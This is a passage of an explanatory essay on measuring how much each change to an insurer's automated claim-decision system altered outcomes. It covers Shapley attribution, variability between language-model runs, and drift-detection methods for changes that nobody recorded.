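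Counting changes instead of flipped cases would give yet another answer. The AI agent wrote one of the four changes, or 25%, but that change accounts for 9% of the flips. Agents' share of commits or deployments can likewise overstate or understate their share of flipped cases.

Weighting all flips equally is also a choice, and it means F counts a refused claim for a cracked phone as much as one for a burned house. If the committee's rule mostly affects expensive claims, its 35,000 flips might involve more money than the analyst's 120,000. The insurer could also add up the money at stake, or count flips separately for each group of customers, as lenders do when they check a new score for discrimination.

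### The 9.5 million claims that no change flipped

The percentages describe only 5% of the year's claims. The other 9.5 million came out as they would have under the old version, but people's decisions determined those outcomes too. For example, a claim with a score of 0.95 is refused under either threshold because someone once decided that high scores should lead to refusal.

The insurer can include older changes by choosing an earlier baseline. If it replays this year's claims through the system as it stood on its first day, more of them will get a different decision, and the people who made those older changes will be counted too. But there is no natural place to stop. Comparing the system with the clerks it replaced would require knowing how they would have decided today's claims.

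Some claims would also have the same outcome under any version the insurer would seriously consider. If a customer with a valid policy sends a receipt for a broken window, the facts and the contract determine the payment, so it makes little sense to look for a meta-decision behind it.

Decisions to leave a setting alone are harder to count. Suppose the committee considers a threshold of 0.85, sees that it would spare 90,000 people a refusal, and keeps 0.80. The committee has decided those cases just as the analyst decided the 120,000, but the version doesn't change and F is zero. The insurer can count such decisions only if it records the proposals it rejects, with their replay results.

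### When changes interact

Flips from separate changes don't always add up as they do in the invented year. Suppose the lower threshold alone flips 120,000 claims and the vendor's new model alone flips 300,000. But the new model gives more claims a score between 0.75 and 0.80, so the two changes together flip 460,000, which is 40,000 more than the sum of their separate effects.

Who gets the extra 40,000 depends on the order in which the insurer counts the changes:

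| Order | Threshold | Vendor's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold first | 120,000 | 340,000 | 460,000 |
| Vendor's model first | 160,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| Average | 140,000 | 320,000 | 460,000 |

The last row gives each change's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all possible orders of the changes. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among those who contributed to it. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) uses it because any single order makes the attribution arbitrary. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the same averaging in work that traces shifts in a measured quantity to their causes.

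Shapley averaging also handles edits that only have an effect together. For example, two of ICE's edits in January 2014 changed some people's risk ratings only in combination. Counting the edits in sequence gives all the credit for those changes to whichever comes second, while averaging gives each edit half.

Such interactions are probably common with language models, because the effect of a new model depends on the prompt. In the study by Yu and colleagues, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of grades under the simple prompt but only 11.5% under one that made the model work through a list of questions. For the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the list instead raised the loss from 4.8% to 11.5%.

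The method requires the insurer to replay every combination of changes, and each added change doubles the number of combinations. Four changes have 16 combinations, counting the one with no changes, and 20 changes have more than a million. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) points out that following one fixed order takes far fewer calculations but ignores how the effect of one change depends on the others. Some combinations may not run at all, for example if a new prompt relies on a feature that the old model lacks.

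The real order also has an advantage for assigning responsibility, because someone judging an approval should use the number that the approver saw or could have seen. If the analyst lowered the threshold after the new model had arrived, a replay that day would have shown 160,000 flips, and the head of claims approved the change on that basis. The Shapley figure of 140,000 is a sensible way to divide a year's total, but it partly reflects a sequence that never happened.

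### Models that give different answers to the same case

A language model may refuse an insurance claim on one run and pay it on the next. Suppose the old and new versions both refuse a borderline claim in three runs out of ten. The update hasn't changed the refusal rate, but if the insurer runs each version once, the outcomes will differ 42% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). With 100,000 such claims, the insurer would count about 42,000 changed decisions that the update didn't cause.

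A better measure uses p(x), the share of repeated runs in which a version refuses claim x:

E = the sum, over all cases i, of |p_new(xᵢ) − p_old(xᵢ)|

If the new version refuses the borderline claim in seven runs out of ten instead of three, the claim adds 0.4 to E. If neither version's answers vary between runs, E equals F. With only a few runs per claim, chance differences will inflate E, so the insurer still needs to compare the old version against itself.

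Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times on each version of two small open models. He counted a change only if it was larger than the usual variation between runs could plausibly explain. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, but accuracy changed reliably on 28% of the questions, improving on some and falling on almost as many.

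For the Llama models, he also tested running each version only once. This method missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the flips it reported were within the normal variation. Some of this disagreement may come from a difference in settings, because the single runs used one that suppresses randomness and the repeated runs did not. An insurer should therefore replay claims with the settings it uses in practice.

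### Retired models and people who adapt

After a vendor retires a model, the insurer can still count flips among old claims if it saved the old model's answers. For this year's claims, it could train an imitation of the old model on those answers, but the imitation's mistakes would look like flips. An imitation that matched the old model 99% of the time would still get 100,000 of 10 million claims wrong, nearly as many as the threshold change flipped.

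Replay also assumes that people would have behaved the same way under either version. Fraudsters who notice more refusals may split one large claim into three small ones. Honest customers may stop claiming for minor damage. Where staff make the final decision, the effect of a change also depends on how they respond to the new recommendations, which is why the study of ICE's 2017 edit used regression discontinuity in time instead of a replay.

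The insurer can measure part of this adaptation by replaying two sets of claims. Suppose the new threshold changes the decision on 120,000 claims from the year before the change but only 90,000 from the year after, because some claimants have learned to avoid suspicion. The averaging method in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* would put the effect of the threshold at 105,000 and attribute the rest of the difference between the two years to the changed claims. Neither replay would include people who gave up and never filed.

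### Finding changes that nobody recorded

Without a change record, an investigator can look for traces of a change in the decision log. A simple change-point test tries every date, compares the refusal rate before and after it, and picks the date with the largest difference. The investigator then shuffles the days many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

This test would easily detect the insurer's threshold change. If the insurer had been refusing 300,000 claims a year, or about 820 a day, the daily count would rise by about 330, while chance would typically move it by about 30. Weekends and storms also affect the count, so a careful test would compare similar days. But the test would miss a new model that refused different people at the same overall rate, as would a canary test.

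A more ambitious approach reconstructs the rule itself. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) uses process mining, which reconstructs how an organization handles its cases from event logs. The software learns a rule from recent cases, such as "loans up to 80,000 get a normal check". It monitors how well the rule predicts new cases, how often each outcome occurs and whether the data have shifted, and derives the rule again when any of these changes enough.

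In a simulated log of 5,000 loan applications, Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma cut the limit from 80,000 to 50,000 halfway through. The software detected the change 505 cases later and identified the new limit. The insurer decides 505 claims in less than half an hour, but its threshold change would change the outcome of only about six of them, so detection would probably take longer. On a real log from a financial institution, the software re-derived its rules 19 times, although they think the rules had probably not changed. An investigator who treated each of those alarms as a hidden meta-decision would have wasted a lot of time.

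More accurate detectors exist for the related problem of noticing when an organization changes the order of steps in a process. In *Machine learning-based detection of concept drift in business processes*, Kraus and van der Aa (2025) turn a log into an image and train a computer-vision model to spot the changes. ("Concept drift" is the field's term for a log that mixes several versions of a process.) On simulated logs with 22,567 change points, the model found 77% of the changes, and about 90% of its alarms were correct. An alarm counted as correct if its distance from the true change was at most 5% of the log's length, or about 18 days in a year-long log.

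For seven older methods, between 46% and 76% of the alarms were correct. One of them found 60% of the changes in clean logs but almost none when 30% of the cases contained random errors. The new method identified 76% of sudden changes but only 62% of gradual ones, which is unfortunate because careful organizations release changes gradually. These results are also little help in judging whether the methods can detect threshold changes, since the insurer scores a claim and then pays or refuses it in the same order whether the limit is 0.80 or 0.75.

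*An Experimental Evaluation of Process Concept Drift Detection* (Adams, Pitsch and colleagues, 2023) found no method that did well on all its criteria, including accuracy, speed and resistance to bad data. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) notes that researchers usually propose self-adjusting methods without any guaranteed limit on false alarms. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask what happened around that date, but it can't identify who made the change.

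An insurer that stamps its claims can test more directly by rerunning a sample of the day's claims each night through a separate copy of the version on the stamp. If the outcomes differ from the log more often than repeated runs normally do, something has changed that the stamp doesn't cover. A similar check could have exposed Knight Capital's eighth server, if Knight had run it on orders from each server before the market opened. It would not have caught Equifax's wrong credit scores, because a lender's rerun would have used the same wrong scores.
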